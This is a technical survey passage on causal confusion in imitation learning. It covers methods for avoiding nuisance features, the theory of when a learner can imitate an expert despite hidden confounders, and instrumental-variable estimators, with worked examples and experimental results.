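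All the features share a past with the action: the previous state and the previous action. The algorithm therefore checks whether a feature still gives information about the action once that past is known. If so, the feature is a cause; otherwise, the algorithm deletes the arrow from the feature to the action. Deleting the arrow relies on faithfulness, the assumption that any independence means a missing arrow.

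De Haan and colleagues tried this on the version of MountainCar that includes the previous action. They measured mutual information, the number of bits of information one variable gives about another, which is zero if the two are independent.

| Feature | Information about the action | Information once the past is known |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Second cause | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
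| Nuisance (previous action) | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

The two causes are the car's position and velocity. MountainCar's physics has no randomness, so the previous position, velocity and action completely determine the current position and velocity. The causes therefore add no information once the past is known, and the algorithm classifies them as features the expert ignores. The nuisance feature is itself part of the past, so its true value in the last column is exactly zero, and the 0.027 bits must be estimation error. The values for the two real causes are smaller than that error.

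The same thing happens with anything that stays fixed during a run. De Haan and colleagues point out that a robot's goal is usually constant, so it is always predictable from the past, however strongly it influences the expert. The test works better when the causes change unpredictably, such as when a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road.

We could also condition on the other current features instead of the past. In the brake-light example, the light adds no information about the expert's action once we know whether a pedestrian is ahead, while the pedestrian adds about 0.07 bits once we know the light. With enough data this gives the right answer, for the same reason that cloning does. But those 0.07 bits come entirely from the 1 percent of frames in which the light doesn't match the pedestrian's presence. The warning lamp in the earlier example always matches it, so neither feature adds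 information once we know the other, and the test can't distinguish them.

Passive methods are even less reliable with images. Park and colleagues tested one that reweights the recordings to estimate each feature's causal contribution. Its median score over the 27 Atari games was −1.5, where 0 is random play and 100 is human level.

### Starting demonstrations in random states

The first frame of a run has no past, so only the way the scene was set up can link a nuisance feature to the expert's action. Pfrommer and colleagues remove that link too, by choosing the starting state at random:

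1. Record runs with random actions and train a β-VAE on them, so that each image becomes a few separate features.
2. Start each expert demonstration in a random state, drawn so that any state is possible.
3. For each feature, look for a state variable that correlates both with the feature in the first frame and with one of the expert's first few actions.
4. Mask the feature if no state variable passes both tests, then clone the expert using the remaining features.

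Suppose each drive starts at random with or without a pedestrian ahead. The pedestrian's presence correlates with what the camera shows and with whether the driver brakes, so the method keeps that feature. The brake light in the first frame can't yet reflect the driver's response to the road, so it correlates with no state variable and the method masks it.

Because these tests compare variables in pairs without conditioning on the past, they still work when the physics is deterministic. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the mask is *conservative*, meaning that with unlimited demonstrations it never removes a feature that influences the expert. The proof assumes faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. It also assumes that the causal graph stays the same over time, and that the expert uses only features that reflect the true state and reacts within a known number of steps.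 With random starts, the method still masks every feature it would have correctly masked without them, and in some systems it can detect a nuisance feature only because of them.

The experiments used two simulated tasks with the previous action shown in a corner of the image. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the color of a square indicated the action. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves to a target, the position of a red dot indicated it. The masked policies did much better than plain clones on both tasks. On CartPole, they came close to a clone trained with the corner covered by hand. On Reacher, they still did worse than such a clone, probably because the β-VAE had not fully separated the dot from the rest of the image.

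The method uses demonstrations instead of queries, and it needs many because each run supplies only one data point per test. The experiments used 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps for CartPole and 2,000 of 200 steps for Reacher. These were easy to collect because the experts were programs. The method also requires setting and measuring the starting state, which is easy in a simulator and harder on a road.

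The guarantee covers only discarding a true cause, and it holds only with unlimited data. In practice the tests ignore correlations below a small threshold, so the method can discard a cause with a weak effect. It can also keep a false cause, such as the warning lamp. The pedestrian sensor switches on the lamp in the first frame too, so the lamp correlates with the pedestrian and, through the pedestrian, with braking, and the method keeps it.

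### Comparing demonstrations from several environments

Nuisance correlations often change from place to place while the expert's reasons stay the same. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, use this difference to learn from recordings alone. In their medical experiment, the learner used intensive-care records to predict when doctors put a patient on a ventilator. They added artificial markers to two training sets and a test set, each with 2,000 patients. The markers matched the doctors' decision 10 percent of the time in the first training set, 20 percent in the second, and 80 percent in the test set.

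Doing the opposite of such a marker is right 90 percent of the time in the first training set and 80 percent in the second. This looks like a good rule if we pool the two sets, where it is right 85 percent of the time, but comparing them shows that its accuracy depends on where the data came from. In the test set it would be right only 20 percent of the time.

The method, ICIL, splits each observation into features that all environments share and noise that is specific to one environment. The policy sees only the shared features. Training encourages the split in three ways:

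- A classifier tries to guess the environment from the shared features, and the network learns to make it fail.
- A penalty reduces the information that the shared features and the noise have in common.
- The two parts together must predict the next observation, so the network can't simply throw information away.

A further penalty discourages actions that the network predicts will lead to situations unlike the expert's.

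ICIL matched the doctors' decisions in 85.5 percent of test cases, compared with 78.3 percent for cloning and 79.4 percent for the best of the other methods. The test used recorded data, and the policy never treated anyone. But the marker's correlation is reversed in the test set, so relying on the marker lowers a policy's score, which would not happen with an ordinary held-out set. ICIL also did best on four simulated control tasks, given 1 to 20 demonstrations from each of two environments. Adding a standard invariance penalty to the older methods generally didn't help.

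Comparing environments takes no extra effort from the expert, but it requires at least two environments in which the nuisance features behave differently. The researchers built that difference into their experiments. The comparison would not eliminate a brake light that works the same way in every car. The method can also discard a real cause. If one hospital has sicker patients, the severity of an illness helps the classifier identify the hospital, so training pushes the network to drop it. Bica and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the causes have the same distribution in every environment, which may not hold for real hospitals.

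An engineer with data from only one environment can sometimes weaken a correlation by removing demonstrations. *CUPID* (2025) estimates which demonstrations lead a policy to fail. In one experiment, a robot had to pull a book off a shelf, either horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were associated with a white background. Removing horizontal pulls with that background rebalanced the data, and the policy succeeded 84 percent of the time. Removing demonstrations can work only if some of the remaining ones break the correlation.

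### Hiding whole objects

OREO, the method that Park and colleagues introduced, needs no extra information from anyone. It discourages the policy from depending on any single object:

1. Train a network called a VQ-VAE, which gives each patch of an image one of 512 codes. Patches that show similar things tend to get similar codes, such as the two paddles in Pong.
2. While cloning the expert, flip a coin for each code and hide all the patches that have it.
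3. Show the policy everything when it acts.

Ordinary dropout hides patches independently, so the visible parts of a digit can still reveal which digit it is. Hiding all patches with the same code is more likely to remove the whole digit.

OREO averaged 105.6 on the 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, compared with 73.2 for plain cloning, 79.0 for dropout and 91.7 for a method that hides random square blocks. The median rose only from 44.1 to 51.2, so a few games account for much of the gain in the average. OREO did worse than cloning in Asterix and Breakout. It also helped in a driving simulator, where success on routes with one turn rose from 43 to 70 percent.

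Park and colleagues also found causal confusion in unmodified Pong. A clone trained on the normal screen played badly when they covered the score, while a clone trained with the score covered played well with or without it.

OREO doubled training time from three hours to six, and lost its advantage over dropout when there were only five demonstrations. More basically, it doesn't identify which objects are causes. It hides the pedestrian as often as the brake light, and shows both when the policy drives. In the earlier example with eight masks, a policy that saw both features was split evenly when they conflicted. OREO can leave a policy with the same conflict, and Pfrommer and colleagues criticize it for only weakening the attention to a nuisance feature.

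A newer method, *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026), is designed to learn the mask from the demonstrations by training it together with the policy, using only the ordinary cloning loss. If a table's color varies while the expert's actions stay the same, training should suppress the color. The method assumes that relevant and irrelevant features are already separate, and it adds no information about features that vary with the action. It would therefore probably keep the brake light, which almost always changes when the driver's action does. The size of the benefit is also unclear, because the paper's abstract reports an improvement of at least 30 percent over other methods in altered environments, while its introduction reports about 9 percent.

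### Recording where the expert looks

A driver braking for a pedestrian normally looks at the road and not at a lamp on the dashboard. A recording of the driver's gaze can therefore separate the pedestrian from the warning lamp even if the two never disagree in the data. *GABRIL* adds this information to the training loss:

Total loss = cloning loss + λ × (mean squared difference between the network's attention map and the gaze map)

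The attention map shows which parts of the image produce the strongest activity in the network's last image-processing layer. The gaze map marks where the expert looked in the current frame and, more faintly, in the frames just before and after it. The neighboring frames are included because people remember what they have just seen and look ahead to what they will need. The weight λ controls how strongly the gaze map influences training. The finished policy doesn't need gaze data.

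The supporting proof has two conditions. Changing a nuisance feature must not change where the expert looks, and the gaze map must determine everything the policy uses. The second condition can't hold for a useful policy. A driver looks at a traffic light whether it is red or green, so the policy can't determine when to stop from gaze alone. In practice, the network learns where to look from gaze and how to act on what is there from the cloning loss.

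The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. The table gives the average improvement over cloning on the Atari games. GMD is an older method that uses gaze to decide which parts of the image to hide during training.

| Method | Normal games | Previous action on screen |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
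| OREO + GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GMD + GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% |

Gaze helped most when the screen contained a known nuisance feature, which is good evidence that gaze counteracts the shortcut. No method was best in every game. In simulated driving, GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2 percent on familiar routes and 8.5 percent on new ones.

Recording gaze requires an eye tracker but little extra time, because the expert is demonstrating the task anyway. In the two games where the researchers tested smaller amounts of gaze data, recording it for 20 percent of the demonstrations still gave reasonable results. Eye tracking is harder away from a screen, where people move around. The equipment used to teach a robot can also change where people look. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) compared the gaze of people doing a task naturally with that of people using three robot-teaching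 devices, and found significant differences between devices when the task was to put a fork on a cup.

A policy guided by the expert's gaze can neglect a cause that the expert hears or sees in peripheral vision, and can keep a nuisance feature that attracts the expert's attention. Gaze also can't separate two features in the same place. If the cheese is always in the corner of the maze, an expert who looks at the cheese is also looking at the corner.

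*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) and *Gaze Prompts* (2026) use gaze data with large robot models that take camera images and verbal instructions. *Gaze2Act* (2026) avoids eye tracking during demonstrations by having annotators mark the target objects and gaze points afterward. However, it uses gaze as an instruction rather than as evidence of what caused an expert's action. When the robot is working, a person wearing camera glasses looks at an object to show which one they mean.

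### Using a description of the task

An expert can make clear that the goal is the cheese and not the corner by saying "go to the cheese". In the user study for *CIVIL*, robots taught with markers and explanations learned the task better than robots taught with ordinary demonstrations, given the same total teaching time.

*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to infer the relevant features from an instruction. Given "Stay away from the laptop", a description of the scene and a demonstration, the model should keep the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand and mask everything else. Training then penalizes the learner if its output changes when the masked features change. The method learns a reward rather than a policy, but a cloned policy could use the same kind of mask. It requires one language model query per pair of demonstration and instruction, and no expert time beyond giving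 the instruction.

A language model's answer reflects what usually matters for a task, which may differ from what this expert responded to. If a driver slows down on a certain street because children often play there, and nobody tells the model, it could mask the street as irrelevant and discard a real cause.

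## When can a learner imitate an expert who sees more than it does?

The remedies so far choose among features that the learner observes, but the expert may act on something the learner can't observe. For example, a human driver may respond to a horn that a self-driving car with only cameras can't hear. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that the learner can sometimes still match the expert. In the paper's example, there may be a car ahead, behind and to the side, each with probability one half. The horn sounds if the number of cars is odd, and the driver should act exactly when it sounds. A learner whose cameras cover all three positions can infer from the cars whether the horn sounded and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, the learner can only guess whether it sounded, so every policy fails half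 the time.

### What it means to match the expert

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a general test for tasks with a single decision. The learner gets demonstrations and a causal graph that includes the action X, the reward Y, which the learner never observes, and any other hidden variables. The *policy space* Π contains every rule for choosing X based on the variables the learner observes before it acts, so removing a camera makes Π smaller.

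The expert's performance is *imitable* if the demonstrations determine a policy π in Π such that

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model that has this graph. P(y) is the distribution of rewards when the expert acts, and do(π) means that π chooses the action instead. The graph shows which variables influence which, but it leaves the equations open. The policy therefore has to match the expert whatever the equations are, including the equation for the reward. The definition requires only a match, so a perfect imitator of a poor driver also drives poorly.

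Researchers in causal inference usually ask instead whether an effect is *identifiable*, which here would mean that the data and the graph determine P(y | do(π)) for each policy π. The effect is never identifiable when the reward is hidden, because two models can match on everything the learner observes and still assign different rewards.

Imitation can still be possible. Suppose the action influences W, W influences the reward, and nothing hidden influences the action. A learner that takes each action as often as the expert does will then produce each value of W, and therefore each reward, equally often, even if it doesn't know how W affects the reward.

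Conversely, a learner can know exactly how well every policy does and still have no way to match the expert. Suppose a hidden fair coin decides the expert's action, W copies the action, and the reward is 1 if W matches the coin. The expert always earns 1. If the rewards had been recorded, the learner could work out the effect of every policy by tracing it through W, but it would find that every policy earns 1/2 on average.

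### When plain cloning is enough

Zhang and colleagues first prove a theorem about direct causes (the "parents" of X in the graph). If the learner observes every direct cause of the expert's action, and no hidden variable influences both the action and something else, then cloning matches the expert. Write Z for the direct causes. The expert's rewards then follow

P(y) = Σ P(z) P(x | z) P(y | do(x), z)

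where the sum runs over all values of z and x. The first factor describes the situations that arise, the second how the expert acts in them, and the third what each action leads to. A new policy changes only the second factor. A learner that copies P(x | z) leaves all three factors as they were, and so earns the same rewards.

Extra inputs do no harm here if data is unlimited, because they add no information about the action once the direct causes are known. The 2019 benchmarks meet these conditions, so Spencer and colleagues could argue that cloning eventually succeeds on them.

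### The backdoor test

If the learner doesn't observe all the direct causes, the answer depends on the paths in the graph. A path is any sequence of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It carries correlation unless some variable on it blocks it:

- A variable where two arrowheads meet, like C in A → C ← B, is a *collider*. It blocks the path unless the policy uses C or something that C influences.
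- Any other variable blocks the path only if the policy uses it.

Zhang and colleagues delete the arrows that leave the action X, which leaves only the paths between X and Y that don't start with the action's effects. A set Z of variables that the learner observes before acting meets the *imitation backdoor criterion* (or π-backdoor criterion) if conditioning on Z blocks all the remaining paths. They prove that the expert is imitable if and only if such a set exists, and that the policy to learn is then P(x | z).

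The "if" part follows from the same three-factor formula. For the "only if" part, the paper shows that whenever no set blocks every path, the hidden variables can be made fair coin flips in such a way that the expert always gets the same reward and every learner gets it only half the time. One of the paper's examples uses drone footage of highways, which shows the cars' speeds and positions but not their tail lights. Imitation is possible if the tail light of the car ahead influences only the driver's action. If it also influences the reward, the path X ← tail light → Y stays open and imitation is impossible.

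The test is quick to run because it only has to check one set, which contains every variable available to the learner that directly or indirectly influences the action or the reward. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) prove in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that if this set fails the test, every other set does too.

### Two coins

An extra input can do harm even with unlimited data. In a small example, U₁ and U₂ are hidden fair coins, and the expert plays X = U₁. The learner sees only W, which is 1 if both coins are 1 and 0 otherwise. The reward Y is 1 if X differs from U₂.

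W is 1 only when both coins are 1, and the expert then always plays 1. When W is 0, three equally likely combinations of coins remain, and the expert plays 1 in one of them. A learner that copies P(X | W) therefore always plays 1 when W = 1 and plays 1 with probability 1/3 when W = 0. A learner that ignores W plays 1 half the time.

| U₁ | U₂ | W | Expert's reward | Average reward, copying P(X given W) | Average reward, ignoring W |
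|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | | | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The relevant path is X ← U₁ → W ← U₂ → Y. W is a collider, so the path is blocked unless the policy uses W. If W is 0 and U₁ is 1, then U₂ must be 0, so among the runs with W = 0 the expert's action is linked to U₂. This link helps the expert, who earns the reward in two of the three cases where W = 0. The copying learner plays 1 just as often, but at random, so its action isn't linked to U₂ and it earns only 4/9 on average.

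The wrong policy gets the better test score here too. Predictions of the expert's action are right 75 percent of the time with W and 50 percent without it. But a policy that always takes the action predicted from W earns only 1/4.

Copying P(X | W) can sometimes earn more than ignoring W. If the reward were 1 when X equals U₂, the demonstrations would look the same and the expert would still earn 1/2, but the copying learner would earn 2/3. Only the learner that ignores W earns 1/2 under both rewards, and imitability requires matching the expert under both. If the expert's action also depended on W, no policy would be guaranteed to match the expert. Ignoring W would leave the path X ← W ← U₂ → Y open, and using W would open the path through both coins.

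Zhang and colleagues ran a driving test with the same structure, based on highway recordings. The learner observed the speed of the car ahead and whether the car on the left was braking. The hidden tail light influenced both the driver and the car on the left, and the weather influenced both the car on the left and the reward. The distance between the learner's reward distribution and the expert's, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.002 when the policy used only the speed of the car ahead and 0.29 when it used both inputs.

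### Using what happens after the action

The backdoor test considers only the graph. When it fails, the actual frequencies in the demonstrations may still make imitation possible, which Zhang and colleagues call *practical imitability*. Their method needs an *imitation instrument*, which has two parts. One is a surrogate S, an observed outcome that carries all of the action's influence on the reward. The other is a set of policies whose effect on S the learner can calculate from the recordings. (This is a different tool from the instrumental variables of statistics.) The learner then looks for a policy in that set with

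P(s | do(π)) = P(s)

Because the action affects the reward only through S, a policy that matches the expert's outcomes S also matches the expert's rewards.

Take a graph in which X influences W, W influences S, and S influences the reward, while a hidden variable U influences both X and S. The learner can't block the path X ← U → S → Y, because S comes after the action. But it can calculate the effect of each action on S with the front-door formula:

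P(s | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(s | x′, w) P(x′)

The formula multiplies the effect of X on W by the effect of W on S. The inner sum averages over the expert's actions x′, which removes the influence of U.

In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, two hidden variables, U and V, are each 1 with probability 0.9. The expert plays 1 if U and V differ, and 0 otherwise. W equals the action 90 percent of the time, and S is 1 if W differs from U. The expert plays 1 in 18 percent of runs and gets S = 1 in 82 percent. A learner that plays 1 just as often gets S = 1 in 70 percent of runs, because its actions do not depend on U.

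From the recordings, the front-door formula gives P(S = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.82 and P(S = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.18. With two actions, the probability of playing 1 should be

[P(S = 1) − P(S = 1 | do(X = 0))] / [P(S = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(S = 1 | do(X = 0))]

The published formula has the two actions swapped. The numerator is 0.82 − 0.82 = 0, so the learner should always take action 0. It then matches the expert's results, though it acts differently from the expert in 18 percent of runs. If the fraction is below 0 or above 1, no mixture of the two actions works.

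Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with W as an image of a handwritten digit instead of a single number. The method's distance from the expert's rewards was 0.06, compared with 0.19 for copying the expert's frequencies.

### Several decisions in a row

Most tasks involve more than one decision. Causal inference already had a sequential backdoor criterion for estimating the effects of a series of actions, but Kumor and colleagues show that it can approve tasks where imitation is impossible. In their example, two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂, decide the outcome:

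1. The expert plays X₁ = U₁.
2. A signal Z appears, which is 1 if the coins differ.
3. The expert plays X₂ = Z.
4. The reward is 1 if an even number of X₁, X₂ and U₂ are 1.

The expert always earns the reward. The learner has to guess X₁, and Z gives it no information about U₂ because the learner doesn't know U₁ either. It earns the reward half the time whatever it does, even though the older criterion is satisfied.

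The corrected version, the sequential π-backdoor criterion, checks each action in a graph where the learner already chooses all later actions. For each later action, this graph replaces the arrows from the expert's reasons with arrows from the learner's inputs. Either the learner's inputs must block every path between the action being checked and the reward, except those that carry the action's own effects, or the action must no longer influence the reward.

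The latter condition allows later actions to make up for earlier mistakes. Suppose a hidden coin flip determines the expert's first action, and a signal Z then reveals the result. The expert's second action repeats the first, and the run succeeds if the second action matches Z. The learner has to guess the first action. It fails half the time if it repeats its guess, as the expert's rule requires, but always succeeds if it follows Z, which always matched the expert's second action in the demonstrations.

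In this example, the learner should use a signal that the expert ignored instead of the expert's actual reason. De Haan and colleagues' advice to find the features the expert responds to therefore applies only if the learner can observe all of them.

The order of events also matters, because imitation would be impossible if Z appeared only after the second action. Kumor and colleagues give an algorithm, FINDOX, that works backward from the end of the task and finds suitable inputs for every action whenever they exist. They prove that if it finds none, no learner can be sure of matching the expert from the graph and the demonstrations alone.

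They also cloned experts in 10,000 randomly generated models for each of several small graphs. In the graph where the second action can make up for the first, the learner's average reward differed from the expert's by 0.04 percent with the right inputs, 0.26 percent with all available inputs, and 0.27 percent with only those the expert used. These small gaps suggest that hidden causes rarely combine to do as much harm as in the coin examples. The criterion protects against the worst case but doesn't predict how much harm a wrong input usually does.

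### Inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains the expert's behavior, then trains a policy to maximize it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) extends the theory to this approach and describes how a learner can use partial knowledge of the reward to consistently outperform the expert.

The two-coin example shows how this is possible. A learner that knew how W and Y are determined would play the opposite of W. When W is 1, U₂ is also 1, so playing 0 always earns the reward. When W is 0, U₂ is 0 in two of the three cases, so playing 1 earns the reward two times in three. The learner's average reward is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4, compared with the expert's 1/2.

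Causal GAIL adapts GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network, D, can't distinguish it from the expert. The causal version shows D only the action x and the inputs z that satisfy the backdoor criterion:

min_π max_D E_expert[log D(z, x)] + E_π[log(1 − D(z, x))]

D estimates the probability that a pair (z, x) came from the expert.

### Mazes with wind and tremors

The early experiments used short tasks with few variables. Tagor and colleagues applied the theory to simulated robots that walk through mazes for up to 1,000 or 2,000 steps. A hidden wind pushes a four-legged "ant" around and disturbs its compass, and hidden tremors shake a humanoid and disturb its vibration sensor. As in their one-step example, these sensors are colliders. The expert knows the ant's heading and the humanoid's speed, while the learner has only the disturbed sensors as substitutes.

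Running FINDOX on a full task of 2,000 steps took 4.1 hours, and the number of inputs it selects grows with every step. Tagor and colleagues solve the problem for a short window of steps and reuse the answer throughout the task, which takes seconds. This is valid if the causal structure is the same at every step and no influence reaches back further than the window. Even if every arrow in the causal graph is short, a chain of hidden common causes can violate the second condition by connecting events that are far apart.

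Clones with safe inputs still drifted off course in the large maze, so Tagor and colleagues combined those inputs with two methods that also learn from trial runs. SQIL assigns a reward of 1 to each recorded expert step and 0 to each learner step, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. Because later rewards count too, training favors actions that lead back to situations the expert visited. IQ-Learn estimates the long-term value of each action so that the estimates imply a reward consistent with the expert's behavior.

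Each method was trained once without the unsafe sensor and once with it, using the same network and settings. The wind or tremors changed between training and testing. The table gives success rates in percent, first without the sensor and then with it.

| Method | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
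| Cloning | 77.9 / 0.0 | 39.8 / 0.0 | 10.4 / 5.4 | 8.0 / 5.0 |
| GAIL | 74.1 / 0.0 | 7.3 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SQIL | 90.7 / 0.0 | 45.0 / 0.0 | 24.7 / 0.1 | 8.0 / 0.0 |
| IQ-Learn | 84.3 / 0.0 | 58.9 / 0.0 | 19.1 / 2.4 | 3.0 / 0.0 |

In the ant mazes, every method failed completely with the compass, but most came fairly close to the expert without it. The large humanoid maze provides little evidence, because even the expert rarely succeeded there and each learner had only 100 test runs instead of 1,000. Over all four mazes, SQIL and IQ-Learn without the compass reached 91 and 90 percent of the expert's average success rate, compared with 74 percent for cloning.

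None of this took any expert time beyond the demonstrations. However, SQIL and IQ-Learn used up to two million steps of practice, which is feasible in a simulator but not on most real robots. During training, when the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, policies with and without the sensor did about equally well, so the practice runs did not reveal the failure.

How much the compass hurts performance depends on how strongly the wind disturbs it. In the medium maze, at 15 percent of full strength, SQIL succeeded in 80.2 percent of runs with the compass and 86.5 percent without it, while GAIL did slightly better with the compass than without. At 50 percent strength, SQIL and IQ-Learn failed every time with the compass. In the large maze, even at 15 percent strength, the best policy with the compass succeeded in only 21.2 percent of runs, compared with 51.8 percent for SQIL without it.

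Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for imitability fail when the ant's orientation is hidden, so the theory doesn't guarantee that any policy will match the expert. In practice, the graph served to identify one sensor to leave out. The experiments are strong evidence that leaving it out matters when conditions change, but Tagor and colleagues designed both the sensor and the change.

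### What if nobody knows the graph?

The main objection to this theory is that it assumes the causal graph is known. The researchers knew the graph was right in the maze experiments because they had built the simulator, but on a real road or in a hospital someone has to draw the graph and could get it wrong.

Kumor and colleagues reply that the requirement is unavoidable when some variables are hidden. A variation on the two-coin example supports them. Suppose W is a warning light that the expert can see and that is on in a quarter of runs. The expert always plays 1 when the light is on, and plays 1 a third of the time when it is off. A run fails only if the light is on and the action is 0. The records of W and X are then exactly the same as in the coin example, but the right policy is the opposite one. Copying P(X | W) succeeds every time, as the expert does, while ignoring W fails in one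 run in eight. So no algorithm can determine from these records alone whether to use W.

In the same two examples, assuming the wrong graph lowers the learner's reward. Mistaking the coins for a warning light reduces it from 1/2 to 1/3, and the opposite mistake reduces it from 1 to 7/8. Held-out error can't reveal either mistake, because W improves the prediction of the expert's action equally in both cases. Tagor and colleagues warn in particular about overlooking an arrow from a hidden common cause to the action, which can make an unsafe set of inputs look safe.

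Partial knowledge of the graph is often enough to choose the inputs, though. For a single decision, Jamshidi and colleagues' result means the learner should use the observed variables that influence the action or the reward, if imitation is possible. An engineer who knows that a compass reading influences neither can leave it out without knowing the rest of the graph. Deciding whether imitation is possible requires knowing more of the graph, because that depends on the hidden common causes.

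More detailed knowledge can also make imitation possible where the ordinary test rules it out. Jamshidi and colleagues study influences that exist only in some contexts. In their example, a driver adjusts their speed to a limit that the learner doesn't observe, but in heavy traffic the limit doesn't affect the driver's speed. Suppose we also know that the limit doesn't affect the reward on an empty road. The ordinary graph has arrows from the limit to both the action and the reward, so imitation looks impossible. But the two arrows are never active in the same traffic, so a learner that observes the traffic can match the driver. However, they prove that deciding imitability with such knowledge is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

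Criteria that use the data, such as imitation instruments, also widen the range of imitable tasks, but they still need a graph. For example, if the action also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses W, the front-door formula gives a wrong answer. Kumor and colleagues add that such methods often have to estimate whole probability distributions, which can take a lot of computation. Some methods make assumptions about the hidden causes instead of requiring a complete graph. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, for example, uses the history of each run as an instrumental variable.

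## How can a policy be estimated when a common cause stays hidden?

An *instrumental variable* is an observed quantity that correlates with the learner's input but not with the hidden cause that distorts the data. Economists use such variables to measure an effect when they can't run an experiment. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to recordings in which something other than the expert disturbs the actions.

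Swamy and colleagues give the example of a pilot trying to fly a small drone straight on a windy day. A gust adds to the pilot's command, so the recorded heading differs slightly from the one the pilot chose. The gust also pushes the drone off course, and the same wind is usually still blowing a moment later. The drone's position is therefore correlated with the wind that distorts the next recorded action. A clone that predicts actions from positions learns some of the wind's effect along with the pilot's behavior. Asking the pilot for the right action at each position would give labels without the wind's effect, but Swamy and colleagues want a method that needs only the recordings.

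### A pilot in gusty wind

A small linear example shows the size of the problem. Let s_t be the drone's distance from its intended line and a_t the recorded correction:

a_t = −0.5 s_t + u_t

s_t = w_t + u_(t−1)

The pilot always steers back half the distance. The gust is u, and w is everything else that moves the drone. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. Gusts one step apart have a correlation of 0.4, and gusts further apart have none. The correlation of w with its own past is 0.8 after one step and 0.64 after two.

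Ordinary regression estimates the pilot's rule as E[s_t a_t] / E[s_t²]. The denominator is 1 + 1 = 2. The numerator is −0.5 × 2 plus the correlation between successive gusts, or −1 + 0.4 = −0.6. The estimate is therefore −0.3, and more data makes it more precise but does not correct it. The clone steers back 30 percent of the distance instead of 50. Here, too, the wrong rule has the lower held-out error, with a mean squared error of 0.92 for −0.3 and 1.00 for the pilot's true −0.5.

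Now take some earlier quantity z, multiply both sides of the action equation by it, and average:

E[z a_t] = −0.5 E[z s_t] + E[z u_t]

If z is uncorrelated with the current gust, the last term is zero, so dividing E[z a_t] by E[z s_t] gives the pilot's rule. The position two steps earlier, s_(t−2), contains only w_(t−2) and u_(t−3), so it is uncorrelated with the current gust. Its average product with the current position is 0.64 and with the action is −0.32, so the estimate is −0.32 / 0.64 = −0.5.

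An instrument must be independent of the noise in the action, correlate with the current state, and influence the action only through that state. A pilot who also reacted to where the drone was two steps ago would violate the last condition.

In this example s_(t−1) also works, and it needs about 3.5 times less data for the same precision because it correlates more strongly with s_t. But if gusts two steps apart had a correlation of 0.1, s_(t−1) would give −0.42, while s_(t−2) would still give −0.5. Going further back protects against longer-lasting noise but requires more data. Using s_(t−10) would take about 125 times as much as using s_(t−1).

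Few real policies are linear. For a policy π of any shape, Swamy and colleagues replace the ratio with a *conditional moment restriction*:

E[a_t − π(s_t) | s_(t−1)] = 0

For every past state, the policy's actions must match the recorded ones on average. DoubIL and ResiduIL are two ways to find such a policy. DoubIL first clones the expert, then uses a simulator and the clone to redraw the current state from each past state. It then trains a second policy on the redrawn states paired with the recorded actions. The redrawn state and the recorded action don't share the same noise, so the second policy can't learn to rely on it. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains a second network to predict, from the past state, the gap between the recorded action and the policy's action, and it trains the policy to leave no predictable gap.

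Both methods came closer to the expert than cloning did in a simulated moon lander and on two simulated robots, with noise that the researchers had added. On the robots, the learned policies nearly matched the expert once they had enough data. The loss is guaranteed to be at most cκεT², where ε is the error in meeting the restriction, κ grows as the instrument weakens, and c depends on the noise. The bound for cloning also grows with T², so an instrument does not protect against compounding errors.

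If the instrumental-variable and cloning estimates are both accurate, they differ by the average noise in each state, which is 0.2 s_t in the example. A large difference despite plenty of data suggests correlated noise, although an invalid instrument would also produce one.

### Separating what the expert sees from what nobody sees

A pilot may also know things that aren't recorded. In Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska's version of the drone example, the pilot has a map of no-fly zones, while neither the pilot nor the learner can observe the wind. The learner should try to infer the map from the drone's history and ignore the wind, but both affect that history.

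Their method, DML-IL, comes from *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. It assumes that the recorded action is

a_t = π_E(s_t, x_t) + u_t

Here π_E is the expert's policy, x_t is what only the expert sees, and u_t is noise with an average of zero. Let h_t be the history of states and actions up to s_t. The learner can't observe x_t, so it aims for the expert's average action given that history:

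π_h(h_t) = E[π_E(s_t, x_t) | h_t]

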